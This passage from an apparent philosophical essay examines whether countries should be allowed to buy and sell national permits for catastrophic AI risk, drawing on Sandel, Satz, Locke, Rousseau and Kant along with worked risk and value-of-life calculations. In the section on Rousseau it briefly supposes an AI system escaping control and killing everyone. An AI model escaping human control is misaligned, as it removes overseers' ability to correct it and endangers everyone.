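### Buying out of a duty

Sandel's second claim is that buyers are paying others to carry out a duty they owe in person. He calls a global market in pollution permits the "outsourcing of an obligation", because a rich country can keep its wasteful habits and pay others to cut back. Heutel and Kelleher compare this with the American Civil War, when men could pay to avoid military service.

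Caney answers, according to Dirix and colleagues, that a purchase may be shabby without being unjust. Someone can have a right to buy a permit and still deserve criticism for refusing to do their share. On that view, one could criticize a country that bought its way out of restraint without concluding that the treaty should forbid the purchase.

The comparison with conscription fits AI badly in one respect. A man who bought his way out of the army escaped the battlefield, but a country that buys AI permits escapes only the duty to hold back its companies and remains as exposed to extinction as the country that sold them. Because the sale leaves the danger with the same people, it also avoids the complaint that carbon offsets shift climate harms from some people to others. Elson accepts in *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms* that offsets probably do this, but he defends them because he thinks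 the shift need not be unjust.

In another respect, the AI sale is worse than the trade Sandel had in mind. He compares a rich country that buys carbon reductions abroad to a hiker who drops his can in the Grand Canyon and hires someone to pick up litter in the Himalayas. The person he hires does remove some litter, but when a country with no AI industry sells its permits, nobody holds back in the buyer's place. The objection has much less force when the seller has an AI industry and closes it down, because the seller then exercises the restraint that the buyer avoids.

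Sandel's third claim is that buying and selling weakens the sense that everyone is giving something up. Under national shares, a seller without an AI industry gives up nothing at home and receives an income, while the buyer gives up some profit. A country that retired its share would make the real sacrifice, because its citizens would forgo the $100 each that people in a neighboring country received for selling. A habit of restraint would be hard to build if restraint were the only choice that earned nothing. But poor countries might not see a treaty as a shared effort either if they were expected to support the cap and got no benefit beyond a lower risk. Payment could strengthen their commitment to the cap while weakening their reasons to retire permits.

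### Filling every slot

The last of Goodin's objections, which he calls indulging some but not all, concerns the purpose of a permit market. Nature can absorb some pollution without much harm, so a few people can pollute safely if everyone else does not, and a price determines which few. In a 1992 paper that Beder quotes, Goodin pointed out that if the world has room for a limited number of "renegades", the economists' models imply that "We ought to make sure that all those slots are taken".

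A permit market puts a price on each unused permit, which gives its owner a reason to find someone who will use it. A limit on harm does not have to create that incentive. Nobody thinks the roads are being wasted when drivers go slower than the speed limit.

This would happen to most national shares of AI risk. Suppose the treaty banned trade and only American and Chinese companies would use permits. The two countries have about 4 and 17 percent of the world's people, so together they could use 21 percent of the cap. The yearly risk would be 2.1 in 10,000, or about 1.7 million expected deaths. If trade were allowed and buyers wanted every permit, the yearly risk would rise to the full 1 in 1,000, or 8.2 million expected deaths. Trade would add about 6.5 million expected deaths by using permits that would otherwise go unused, without anyone breaking or loosening the cap.

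Goodin's objection is stronger here than it was for pollution. If a river can absorb some waste harmlessly, leaving that capacity unused may achieve very little, and whatever the factory would have produced is lost. Catastrophic risk has no such harmless portion. The first permit adds almost exactly the same chance of disaster as the last, so leaving a permit unused always makes people safer.

Trade would add danger if governments set the cap at the most risk they could tolerate, because a market would make that limit the normal outcome. A defender could say that negotiators would expect full use and set the cap at the total risk they were willing to accept. Trade would then add no danger, because without it they could raise the cap almost fivefold and let the United States and China create the same total risk.

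Governments could also design the market to leave some slots empty. Page suggests encouraging people to retire carbon allowances, for example by giving charitable status to organizations that buy them and never use them. An AI treaty could cancel half of every batch sold abroad. In the example, the United States and China would use their own 21 percent and half of the remaining 79 percent, for a total risk of about 6 in 10,000. The sellers would probably earn less, but the scheme would no longer rest on the assumption that all the tolerable danger ought to be created.

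### Whether a just target settles the matter

Heutel and Kelleher think the objection about duty depends mostly on the policy behind the price. In their view, whether a rich country is evading its obligations depends on how just the target is and how fairly the policy distributes income, pollution and revenue. They suggest, without claiming to prove it, that if the target is just and the distribution is fair, people who comply by paying may be doing everything their civic duty requires. They also notice that Goodin and Sandel both end up worrying about how prices affect the choice of target.

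For the buyer, the reply holds up fairly well even when the target is a probability of extinction. If 1 in 1,000 a year were a just cap, a company with valid permits would not be shirking a duty to create less risk than that. But it is hard to know that the cap is just and to keep it just. A risk of 1 in 1,000 repeated every year for a century adds up to a 9.5 percent chance of extinction. A cap that people could accept for a few years might be indefensible if it were permanent, so somebody would have to keep pressing to lower it.

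With pollution, visible damage helps create pressure to tighten the cap. An AI cap could be far too loose without any visible sign. If the true risk of extinction were 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of getting through ten years without one would be about 99 percent, and if the risk were ten times as high, it would still be about 90 percent. Regulators would therefore learn very little from ten years without an extinction, though those years might reassure everyone else. The pressure to tighten the cap would have to come largely from people's unease about a danger they could not see, and the critics fear that a price would dull that unease. Heutel and Kelleher's reply assumes that the target can remain just however the price affects attitudes, which is harder to assume for AI risk than for pollution.

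Experiments can test whether prices dull moral concern, but, as Sandel points out in Boston Review's *Keeping Markets in Their Place*, they cannot show that the concern was worth keeping. He was answering critics including the philosopher Debra Satz, who had complained that worries about corruption "offer little guidance about where and when to use markets". Her complaint has force when people disagree about how to value a forest or a school, but less here, because people with very different ideas of a good life can agree that a chance of killing everyone should trouble whoever creates it.

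Sellers would also acquire a financial interest in the cap, which could favor either tightening or loosening it. If cutting the cap by a tenth raised the price of permits by more than about 11 percent, sellers would earn more from fewer permits, much as oil exporters can gain by pumping less. If the price rose by less than that, they would lose money and have a reason to resist the cut. A government could vote for a lower cap one year and against it the next because the market had changed, with no new evidence about the danger.

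## The case that the terms could not be fair

Debra Satz thinks that worries about corruption give little guidance on where to use markets. She judges a market by who makes the deal, how badly they need it, and what happens to the people it affects. A government with heavy debts and no AI industry might sell its permits because it had little choice, on behalf of citizens who knew almost nothing about the risk. The terms could then be unfair even if everyone took the danger as seriously as before.

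### Four marks of a noxious market

In the chapter "Noxious Markets" of her book *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale* (2010), Satz identifies four features of the markets that people find most objectionable. *Weak agency* means that people know too little about what they are agreeing to, or that someone else makes the deal for them. *Vulnerability* means that one side needs the deal so badly that it would accept almost any terms. A market does *extreme harm to individuals* when it leaves them without the well-being, or the control over their own lives, that a decent life requires. It does *extreme harm to society* when it stops people dealing with one another as equals.

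A market can be noxious on some of these counts and not on others. Satz's example is the trade in diamonds that pays for civil wars. People object to this trade because it prolongs the killing of people who had no part in it. Inequality between buyers and sellers has little to do with the objection, and nobody thinks that selling a diamond degrades it.

Agency would be weak in most sales of AI permits, because the citizens would not make the deal themselves. Satz, in *I am Debra Satz, co-host of the 'Philosophy Talk' radio show*, gives the similar example of dictators who take on debt on behalf of their populations. An elected government would do better, but it would still know much less than the buyer, whose engineers would have tested their own systems. The seller's finance ministry would see only what the assessors reported. If they had underestimated the risk tenfold, the country would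 have accepted ten times the risk it intended. Satz suggests better information as a remedy for weak agency, so a treaty could let the sellers' own experts inspect the buyers' test results, though this would not provide knowledge that the buyers also lack.

Equal shares give rich and poor countries the same number of permits per person, but poor countries are less free to keep theirs. A rich country without AI companies could retire its share and hardly notice the lost income, whereas a government that cannot pay its nurses would find that very hard. Satz describes a desperately poor man who sells an asset at a fire-sale price. The sale improves his life, but no one with a decent alternative would have accepted the offer. A single world auction would protect poor countries from the worst of this, since every seller would get the same price however badly it needed the money, but the poorest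 would still be the first to sell.

Banning the sale would take a source of income from poor countries without relieving their poverty. Satz warns against assuming that a noxious market should be illegal, and when the problem is vulnerability, she suggests redistributing income or creating other ways to meet the need. If rich countries were willing to pay for it, a fund that bought poor countries' permits at the market price and retired them would give the sellers the same money without the danger.

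Whether the sale does extreme harm to individuals depends on how one treats small chances. Everyone's death would be an extreme harm, but its probability in the worked example is 2 in 100,000. Satz counts the risk of serious future harm against the trade in toxic waste, so she would presumably count it here. But if any small risk of death made a market noxious, the market in ladders would be noxious too. Her concern with people's say over their own lives suggests that the length of the sale matters. If a country sells fifty years' permits at once instead of one year's at a time, people who are now children lose the chance to refuse later sales.

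The AI sale does better than the waste trade on equal standing, because the buyer's citizens run the same risk of extinction as the seller's. Satz discusses the *Titanic*, whose passengers, as she tells it, could buy tickets with or without a guaranteed place in a lifeboat. The economist Thomas Schelling thought that people too poor for a safe ship might be allowed to sail on a cheaper one without lifeboats, but not on the same ship as passengers who had them. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff adds that a captain who was sure of his place might steer a riskier course. Extinction would spare no one, so the buyer, like a captain without a guaranteed place, has reason to be careful. But a lesser catastrophe might spare some people. If an engineered disease spread around the world, rich countries might well get the vaccine first, and a buyer that expected this would have less reason to be careful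 than the people whose permits it had bought.

Satz (2023), in *Democracy & "Noxious" Markets*, gives another example, which closely resembles an unused permit. One person has a vote he does not want to use, another badly wants to influence the election, and a sale seems to benefit both. Satz objects that the sale would break the rule of one person, one vote, and that voters do not fully own what they would be selling. She had argued earlier that a market in votes would give the rich disproportionate power, because the poor would be far more likely to sell. National shares of permits, like votes, are equal per person, and a country without an AI industry can use its permits only to limit the risk. If poor countries sold and rich ones bought, everyone's level of risk would depend mostly on what the rich wanted. The comparison is imperfect because governments would still negotiate the cap,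 and buying permits would not give a country more say in where it was set.

### Putting a price on a small risk

Whether a price is too low depends on what the exposure is worth. Economists often measure this with the *value of a statistical life*, which is the money people accept for a small added risk of death, divided by the size of that risk. If 100,000 workers each take a job that pays an extra $100 a year and adds 1 in 100,000 to their annual chance of dying, the value is $100 divided by 1/100,000, or $10 million. Together the workers receive $10 million a year for a risk that kills one of them on average, though none of them has agreed to certain death for that amount.

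The value of a statistical life is lower for people with low incomes, because they have less to spend on safety and more urgent uses for extra pay. In *Potential gains from trade in dirty industries*, Johnson asks whether someone close to starving would take a better-paid job that exposed them to pollution. Johnson cites figures showing that output per person in developing countries was about a sixth of the level in developed countries between 1950 and 2000. If the value of a statistical life were proportional to income, people in developing countries would accept $1 for a risk that people in developed countries would want $6 to bear.

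The value of a statistical life need not rise in proportion to income. Its *income elasticity* is the percentage by which it rises when income rises by 1 percent. With a constant elasticity *e*, a sixfold gap in income produces a gap of 6^*e* in the value of a statistical life. That is about 2.4 to 1 if *e* is 0.5 and nearly 15 to 1 if *e* is 1.5. Whatever the elasticity, the lower figure does not mean that poor people care less about staying alive.

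### The World Bank memo

A memo signed by Lawrence Summers, the World Bank's chief economist, circulated within the Bank in December 1991. It suggested that the Bank encourage dirty industries to move to poor countries. According to Harvard Magazine's *Toxic Memo* (2001), the economist Lant Pritchett wrote it. Pritchett says the passage was an ironic aside in a seven-page critique of a draft report, and that somebody later removed the rest so that it looked like a policy proposal. Summers took responsibility for the memo, though he told the *New Yorker* in 1998 that its basic sentiment was "obviously all wrong".

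The argument outlived the scandal because it follows from assumptions that many economists actually use. *Pollution Transfers and School Vouchers* (Hausman and McPherson, 2010) treats it as an instance of standard welfare economics. The text, which circulates online as *The Lawrence Summers Memo* (Summers, 1991), gives three reasons. First, pollution that damages health reduces people's earnings, so its monetary cost is lowest where wages are lowest. Second, the first units of pollution probably do little harm, so clean countries can take more of it with little damage. Third, demand for a clean environment rises steeply with income. For example, people worry more about a one-in-a-million change in the odds of prostate cancer where they live long enough to get it than where 200 in every 1,000 children die before the age of five.

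Lost earnings are a cruder measure than the value of a statistical life, but both assign a lower cost to the same injury when the injured person is poor. Moving toxic waste to a poorer country therefore lowers the calculated cost of the harm, because it changes who gets hurt. Selling an AI permit does not move the danger, so low wages in the selling country do not reduce the harm. They only lower the price its government might accept, which saves the buyer money. The memo's main argument therefore fails for AI permits even on its own terms.

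The point about harmless first units also fails, because even the first unit of catastrophic risk is harmful. The comparison with child mortality is stronger. A child in the memo's poor country had a 20 percent chance of dying before age five, which is 10,000 times the risk from the whole share in the worked example. Parents there could reasonably care more about clean water than about AI.

The memo ends with the argument that the moral objections to its proposal would work about as well against every other plan for freer trade. Satz's four marks are one way to answer this. Poor farmers may sell soybeans under pressure, but they know what they are selling, they usually make the sale themselves, and nobody expects it to cause deaths.

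### Whether the seller is left worse off

Johnson defends the memo's conclusion without irony. In a voluntary trade, each side gives up something it values less than what it gets. Rich people will pay a lot to be rid of pollution, and poor people may need the money for more pressing dangers, so both can gain. Johnson calls it a fallacy to assume that a poor person must value avoiding pollution as highly as a rich person does. On this view, outsiders who stopped a poor country from selling its permits would be imposing their own priorities on people who had weighed the risk and preferred the money.

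Satz reports Hausman and McPherson's reply that the argument treats whole nations as if they were people. They call this step a "cheat" because some very poor people live where the waste will end up, and the trade might make them much worse off even if their country gained on average. Extinction risk is not concentrated on people who live in one place, so paying every citizen an equal dividend would answer part of this objection.

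A dividend equal to the average compensation citizens would want would still be unfair to some of them, because they would want different amounts. Suppose half would want $30 to bear the added risk and the other half only $10. A $20 dividend matches the average but leaves half the country worse off by its own reckoning. Economists get many of their figures for such compensation from the labor market, where cautious workers can turn down dangerous jobs, but cautious citizens cannot opt out of a national sale.

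### What the worked example would cost

The country in the worked example has 2 percent of the world's people, and its share adds a risk of 2 in 100,000. If a statistical life is worth $1 million there and an average of $3 million elsewhere, each citizen's exposure is worth $20 (2 in 100,000 times $1 million), and the exposure of all 164 million citizens is worth $3.28 billion. The exposure of each of the 8.036 billion people elsewhere is worth $60, or about $482 billion in total.

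A government that considered only its own citizens could accept any price above $3.28 billion. At that price, the buyer would pay for less than 1 percent of the exposure the sale releases.

The general formula is short. With *s* for the seller's fraction of world population, as before, let *v* be the value of a statistical life in the selling country and *w* the value elsewhere. The seller's citizens have exposure worth *s²RNv*, and everyone else's is worth *s*(1 − *s*)*RNw*. A price that just covers the citizens therefore covers this fraction of the total:

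*sv* / (*sv* + (1 − *s*)*w*)

The risk cap *R* and the world's population *N* cancel out, so tightening the cap would not make the fraction any larger. The money values do matter, and they are all assumptions:

| Assumed value of a statistical life in the selling country | Assumed value elsewhere | Citizens' exposure | Exposure elsewhere | Part of the total that the lowest price covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
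| $0.5 million | $3 million | $1.64 billion | $482 billion | 0.3% |
| $1 million | $3 million | $3.28 billion | $482 billion | 0.7% |
| $1 million | $10 million | $3.28 billion | $1,607 billion | 0.2% |
| $3 million | $3 million | $9.84 billion | $482 billion | 2% |
| $10 million | $3 million | $32.8 billion | $482 billion | 6.4% |

Poverty makes the shortfall worse, but most of it comes from the seller's small population. If every life had the same value, the price would still cover only 2 percent of the exposure. Even if the seller were rich and the method valued its citizens' lives at more than three times the world average, the price would cover less than a tenth. If the seller had 17 percent of the world's people, the price would cover about 6 percent at the original values of $1 million and $3 million.

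These are the lowest prices a government might accept, and competition among buyers could push the actual price higher. Paying everyone at the assumed values would cost the buyer about $485 billion for a fiftieth of the cap. At $100 per citizen, the figure used earlier, the country would still receive only $16.4 billion, about 3 percent of that amount.

The calculation also leaves out the benefits of the AI work. If the work brought people elsewhere cheaper medicines or better harvests worth more than $60 a year per person, they would benefit overall even without payment. But the permit would not require the buyer to produce such benefits or share them.

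Even a low price might bring in enough money to save many lives. Assume the selling government can save one life for every $5,000 it spends on clean water and vaccines. Its $3.28 billion would save 656,000 people, while the sale would cause an expected 3,280 deaths among its own citizens and 164,000 worldwide. Even if foreigners count equally, the sale saves four lives for every expected death. Lives saved would equal expected deaths if saving each life took $20,000. Someone who cares only about the expected number of deaths has a serious reason to favor the sale, provided the money reaches these programs and the assessors have not underestimated the risk fourfold. Satz would probably point out that rich countries could pay for the vaccines without asking for a permit in return.

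### When everyone dies at once

That comparison treats an extinction as 8.2 billion ordinary deaths. The value of a statistical life comes from small risks that people run separately, and it is unreliable outside those conditions. Someone who accepts $20 for a 2 in 100,000 risk of death would not accept $1 million for certain death, although the same rule produces both figures. One country's share of the risk for one year is small enough for the rule to work, but if every country sells for a century under the same cap, each person faces a 9.5 percent chance of dying this way. The rule would price that risk at $95,000. Few people would accept that amount just because they had once accepted $20 for a tiny fraction of the risk.

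The deaths would also happen together. When one of the 100,000 workers dies, her children may still grow up, and her colleagues can help support them. In an extinction, her children die too, and everything else she hoped would outlast her is lost. Adding up the value of each life counts every death but leaves out that further loss. Economists cannot estimate its size from wages because no job offers extra pay for accepting a risk that everyone dies.

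The terms leave out people not yet born, who draw no wages and sign no contracts. Suppose that without a catastrophe humanity would last another thousand years, with 100 million births a year. Extinction would prevent those 100 billion lives, so a 2 in 100,000 risk of it means an expected loss of 2 million future lives, about twelve times the 164,000 expected deaths among the living. Philosophers disagree about whether a life that never begins is a loss to anyone. Someone who thinks it is will find every price in the table far too low, and the 656,000 lives saved through better health care too few to justify the sale.

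### What payment can repair

Payment can partly make up for smaller harms after they happen. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick held that something fully compensates a person for a loss if it "makes him no worse off than he otherwise would have been". He used the idea to explain why people may do risky things without first asking everyone they endanger, as long as they commit to compensating anyone they hurt. An AI company could make the same promise about extinction at no cost, because no one would be left to compensate.

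Paying people in advance for bearing a risk is different from compensating those who are injured. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) illustrates the difference with the case of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies. Jeb lives under a flight path with ten million others who never fly, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of being hit by falling debris. The airlines could pay everyone $0.50 beforehand, or they could pay $500,000 to each person who is injured. With ten injuries expected, either scheme should cost $5 million. But when debris takes off Jeb's arm, it would be callous to tell him that he has already had his fifty cents.

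The $20 in the worked example is a payment of this kind, a million dollars multiplied by a small chance. If an AI disaster left survivors, a treaty could make the buyer pay them as well, perhaps through compulsory insurance. If it caused extinction, the advance payment would be all that anybody got. It is not clear that paying only in advance would then be callous. Jeb's case seems heartless because money is kept from an injured man who could use it, whereas after an extinction nobody would be left to use the money.

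Endörfer works within contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Each person may object only on their own account, so a thousand small complaints do not add up to a large one. Contractualists disagree about when to measure a complaint. On the *ex ante* view, Jeb's complaint is slight because it concerns a one-in-a-million chance. The *ex post* view, which Endörfer prefers, gives an injury its full weight when somebody will almost certainly suffer it, even if nobody yet knows who.

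Both views count against terms that pay only the seller's citizens. If the buyer could afford to pay people in other countries too, those people would be better off with payment and could reasonably reject a rule that left them out.

The ex post view gives an odd result when applied to the sale itself. Endörfer regards death as a harm that nobody can compensate, and he would generally forbid a practice that was almost sure to kill someone unless forbidding it would lead to more deaths. If a year's permits were certain to kill 164,000 people scattered around the world, his view would forbid issuing them for profit. The permits in the worked example carry the same 164,000 expected deaths, but most probably nobody dies, so they fall below his threshold and the ban may not apply. He notes that contractualists disagree about how to discount harms in such cases. It is hard to believe that permits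 become more acceptable when the same expected deaths come from a small chance of killing everyone.

The result also depends on how long the practice continues. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of extinction reaches 95 percent after about 3,000 years. At 3 percent a month, the rate implied by the AI Futures Project's example for three companies, it reaches 95 percent in about eight years. A contractualist who judges the whole practice, as Endörfer does with air travel, would find it much easier to condemn the looser limit.

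In *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, Hayenhjelm doubts that leaving someone no worse off is enough, even when it is possible. If it were, people could do whatever they liked to someone poor enough, as long as they paid for his food and schooling. She also distinguishes the harm an act does from the wrong. A thief who replaces a stolen bicycle has made up for the loss, but he has still taken what was not his. If he steals and replaces it every week, he is treating the owner's rights as something he may violate as long as he replaces the bicycle.

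Hayenhjelm thinks that inferring consent from preferences takes away a person's right to decide when they know enough to agree. This objection applies to an economist who might argue that people who accept $20 evidently do not mind the risk. A voter who has read only one candidate's program may prefer that candidate today, but nobody may cast her vote for her for that reason. Using the value of a statistical life goes further, because it applies the amounts some workers accepted for some risks to citizens whom nobody asked about this one.

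In her view, compensation can right a wrong only when it expresses regret and an intention not to repeat the act. A payment made before the harm cannot do that, and a government that planned to sell again next year could hardly claim to regret this year's sale. Advance payment can still persuade people to accept a risk or make its burdens more equal. People who live beside a nuclear power plant bear more danger than people far away, so paying them makes the arrangement fairer. But everyone already bears extinction risk equally, so paying only the selling state's citizens would make the arrangement less equal.

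### A bet that nobody can collect

A seller could not easily rely on a market to find a fair price for extinction risk. In an ordinary market, someone who knows that the wheat harvest has failed can buy wheat while it is too cheap and profit later, and the buying pushes the price up. But no one could collect on a correct bet on extinction, because both the winner and the person who owed the money would be dead. People in online forum debates about AI quickly run into this problem when they look for a market that would combine many people's estimates of extinction risk to decide whether a company should build a new system.

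Someone who thinks the world is in great danger could get money upfront by taking a loan that falls due only if the world survives, but the gain would be small. A borrower who expected a 10 percent chance of extinction over ten years should be willing to pay about one percentage point more in annual interest than one who expected none. Ordinary doubts about whether the borrower will repay could easily hide a difference of that size, and if the expected chance were 2 in 100,000, the difference would be too small to detect.

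Permit prices would not show what citizens should be paid for the risk. A participant in one of these debates imagined an auction for the right to train a limited number of AI systems each year, and objected that the bids would show which company expected to make the most money from success, not which was least likely to cause a disaster. A government selling its share would learn from the price how badly companies wanted to build AI, but almost nothing about what its citizens were giving up. Some people in these debates have settled for insurance and bets on questions that will soon be answered, such as how a copyright lawsuit against an AI company will end. Those markets can pay their winners, but learning to price copyright claims doesn't give an insurer any way to know whether $20 is a fair price for a small chance of extinction.

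## The case that no government has the authority

Some critics hold that a government has no power to sell its citizens' exposure to catastrophic AI risk, so a contract to do so is void. The buyer would gain no permission, even if the terms were generous and the whole country wanted the money. The idea comes from seventeenth- and eighteenth-century arguments about whether a people could make itself the property of a king.

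### Locke and the soldier's penny

John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that a government has only the powers that individuals hand over to it. He thought people had no right to destroy themselves, because God made them and they belong to him. Since "no body can give more power than he has himself", people cannot give anyone a power to take their lives at will, and a legislature therefore lacks that power too. In modern terms, Locke treats life as an *inalienable right*, one that its holder cannot choose to give up or transfer.

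Governments still send people to their deaths, and Locke had to explain why they may. An officer can order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon, and a general can have him hanged for deserting his post, but neither can take a penny of the soldier's money. Locke argues that an army needs absolute obedience to preserve itself and the country, and that the soldier's money has nothing to do with that purpose.

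Locke uses the example to defend property and does not discuss an officer who takes payment to order the march, but his reasoning easily extends to that case. If a foreign prince paid the officer to send the soldier against the cannon in a quarrel that did not threaten the country, the order would have no more to do with preserving the country than taking the soldier's penny would.

The premise about suicide is a weaker argument against AI permits than it seems, even for readers who share Locke's theology. A permit allows work that has a small chance of killing everyone, but it does not let the buyer kill anyone at will. People can accept small chances of death for money, as roofers do. Locke allowed people to sell themselves into what he called drudgery, under a master who could neither kill nor maim them. If each citizen may accept a risk of 2 in 100,000 for pay, the rule that nobody can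 transfer a power he lacks does not by itself stop a government from accepting that risk for them.

The rule supports a much stronger objection on behalf of foreigners. The citizens of the country in the worked example can at most accept the danger to their own 164 million people. The permits also endanger 8 billion others, and the citizens never had the power to accept that danger for them, so they could not have passed it to their government. This is true however small the risk is and however united the country is. Goodin's complaint about selling what belongs to somebody else applies almost literally here.

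Locke also denied that a whole society could hand over its preservation to the "absolute will and arbitrary dominion of another". A company that works under a cap and on-site inspection does not have that kind of dominion. It would come closer to having it if the selling state kept no right to inspect or halt the work.

### Rousseau's father

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau disputes the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius's claim that a people can subject itself to a king just as a man can make himself a slave. Rousseau says that to alienate something is to give or sell it, and he asks what a people could get in exchange for itself, since a king lives off his subjects and does not feed them. A buyer of AI permits could answer that it would bring money from outside.

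Rousseau's next point is harder to answer. Even if a man could give himself away, he could not give away his children, because their liberty belongs to them. An arbitrary government would therefore need every new generation to accept it, and a government that depended on their acceptance would no longer be arbitrary.

Rousseau lets a father set conditions for his children's preservation and well-being while they are too young to judge. He only forbids the father to give them away irrevocably and without conditions. This seems to allow a country to sell one year's permits, since it could refuse to sell the next year's. But an AI system built under those permits may outlast them. If it escaped control twenty years later, people who were children at the time of the sale would face the danger as adults and could no longer refuse it. If it then killed everyone, the loss would be more permanent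 than slavery, because enslaved people may have descendants who might win back their freedom.

Rousseau gave the state more power over life than this suggests. In a later chapter (*The Right of Life and Death* in the Standard Ebooks edition), he argues that people may risk their lives to preserve them, just as a man who jumps out of a window to escape a fire is not accused of suicide. Citizens who want the state's protection must accept the dangers that come with it, and they may not judge each danger for themselves. If the prince tells a citizen that the state needs him to die, he ought to die, because he has lived in safety on that condition. Even in this argument, the citizen owes his life in return for security, not money.

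### Kant's potatoes

Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795), an essay in the form of a peace treaty, includes an article that forbids any state to acquire another by inheritance, exchange, purchase or donation. He says a state is a society of people, and nobody can own it the way they own the ground it occupies. He applies the same ban to a state that hires out its troops to another for use against an enemy the two do not share, because its subjects are then "used and also used up". Britain had paid several German princes for soldiers to fight in America in the 1770s and 1780s.

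Renting out soldiers is the closest thing in these texts to selling AI permits, because in both cases a government takes foreign money and its own people risk death for somebody else's project. The soldiers were far more likely to die, and they had to fight, while citizens whose government sold permits would go about their lives as before. But the AI risk would also fall on children, whom the princes left at home. Under Kant's condition about a shared enemy, a government would look more like an ally than like a prince renting out his regiments if the buyer wanted the permits to develop defenses against a pandemic that threatened both countries.

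Kant returned to the subject in the "Doctrine of Right", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* dates to February 1797. In a passage in Liberty Fund's *Kant believed that citizens must give their free consent via their representatives*, he considers how a monarch might justify leading his subjects to war as if to a hunt. The monarch might argue that he produced most of his subjects and so may use them as people use potatoes and farm animals, which human labor produced. Kant replies that citizens share in making the law and are ends in themselves, so they must consent, through their representatives, to each declaration of war. By analogy, a parliament that ratified the AI treaty would not have approved each later sale.

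This passage is hard to reconcile with the claim that the sale is void whatever the people want, because Kant bases the state's right to demand such dangerous service on their consent. He does not discuss whether consent could also have justified renting out the troops. A defender of the sale can read him as objecting to princes who never asked for consent. A critic can read his ban on buying states as covering even willing ones, because Kant thinks absorbing a state turns it into a thing.

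Kant also expected consent to make countries careful. Citizens who would have to fight a war and pay for it would hesitate to start one, while a king who keeps his banquets and hunting parties may start one for trivial reasons. This check would be weak for AI permits. In the worked example, the citizens get all the money and suffer 2 percent of the expected deaths. Much like Kant's king, they would be consenting to harm that falls mostly on others, since the other 98 percent of the deaths would be among people who are not citizens.

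### Protection and revenue

One can infer from Locke's soldier, Rousseau's window and Kant's rented troops that a government may expose its citizens to death to protect them but not to raise revenue, though none of these writers states that rule. The rule is too strict. For convenience, governments set speed limits high enough that some people die, and few people doubt their authority to do so. A more plausible rule is that a government may run a deadly risk only for the sake of the people who bear it. This would allow the speed limits but not the sale of permits to pay for a president's palace.

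The rule also explains how a government could have the authority to sign the treaty but not to sell its share. Signing protects its people, because the cap lowers the risk they face. If the government then sells permits that nobody would otherwise have used, it raises that risk again in exchange for money.

A poor state could object that it needs the money to protect people. Its government might accept as little as $3.28 billion, which at the costs assumed earlier would save 656,000 people if all of it were spent on clean water and vaccines. An extinction would kill them too, but at odds of 2 in 100,000 that lowers the expected number saved by only about 13. Locke thought the law of nature required that people be preserved "as much as possible", and by that standard the sale looks more like the officer's order than like taking the soldier's penny. A country where thousands of children die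 from dirty water is also somewhat like Rousseau's burning house. Calling the money revenue doesn't answer the objection, since governments pay for all their clinics out of revenue.

The objection succeeds against the simple rule. But it matters a great deal how much of the money goes to saving lives and whose deaths the government counts:

| Part of the $3.28 billion spent on saving lives | Lives saved | Lives saved minus expected deaths among citizens | Lives saved minus expected deaths worldwide |
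|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3,280 | 0 | −160,720 |
| 10% | 65,600 | +62,320 | −98,400 |
| 25% | 164,000 | +160,720 | 0 |
| 100% | 656,000 | +652,720 | +492,000 |

If only citizens count, the government breaks even by spending half a percent of the money on saving lives, and it could spend the rest on the palace. If everyone counts, it has to spend a quarter of the money on saving lives to break even. Locke could not easily count only citizens, because he says the fundamental law of nature is the preservation of mankind.

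Ordinary budgeting makes it hard to check a government's claim that it sold to protect its citizens. Suppose the health ministry had already planned to spend $3.28 billion of tax money on clinics. The government could pay for the clinics out of the sale and use the taxes for the palace. The accounts would show all the money from the sale going to health, although the sale had saved no extra lives. To support its claim, the government would have to show that its total spending on health had risen.

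The state would also have to show that it had no safer way to raise the money. The man in Rousseau's example jumps because the fire leaves him no better way out. A state that no one will lend to and that collects almost no tax may be in his position. A state is not in his position if it could tax its mining companies properly or sell its permits to a fund that retires them.

For every citizen who bears the added risk, 49 people abroad bear it too. In the window example, the man would be jumping onto a crowded street. Locke's officer may send his own soldiers to the cannon, but not a passing traveler, even if the traveler's death would save four of them. Governments that signed a treaty allowing trade have at least agreed to the practice, whether or not they had the authority to, but governments outside the treaty have not.

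### Government as trustee

Locke called the legislature's authority "only a fiduciary power to act for certain ends". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, manages another person's affairs and must put that person's interests first. In *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016), the legal scholars Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent set out a theory of international law based on this idea. They argue that a state holds its powers in trust for the people under its authority, so it may not dominate those people or use them as mere instruments. In their view, this is why some rules, such as the bans on slavery and torture, bind even states that have not agreed to them. They also think that states have fiduciary duties to humanity as a whole.

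A trustee may sell a family's house and invest the proceeds, and those who run pension funds regularly take risks with other people's savings. The law forbids trustees to profit personally without permission, to favor some beneficiaries unfairly or to act carelessly. A government that got a good price, checked the assessors' work and paid every citizen the same dividend might meet all of these standards, at least toward its own people. The bigger difficulty is that it would be gambling with its citizens' lives, which no ordinary trust lets a trustee do. If a pension fund does badly, its members lose money and can sue.

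Under trust law, adult beneficiaries who understand what they are agreeing to can usually consent to what would otherwise be a breach of trust. Children and people not yet born cannot, but an English court can approve changes to a trust on their behalf, generally only if the changes benefit them. Selling permits might pass that test for a small child in a very poor country, because vaccines bought with the proceeds could reduce her chance of dying by far more than the permits raise it. It is much less clear how a judge could apply the test to the unborn. Better clinics would help people who are eventually born, but extinction would prevent anyone from being born, and lawyers have no settled way of weighing that loss.

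The duty to humanity makes the sale harder to defend. If a government is a trustee for foreigners as well as its own citizens, the sale gives it a conflict of interest, because its citizens get the money and foreigners suffer most of the expected deaths. A trustee with such a conflict normally has to step aside or get permission from both sides.

### Wenar's conditions

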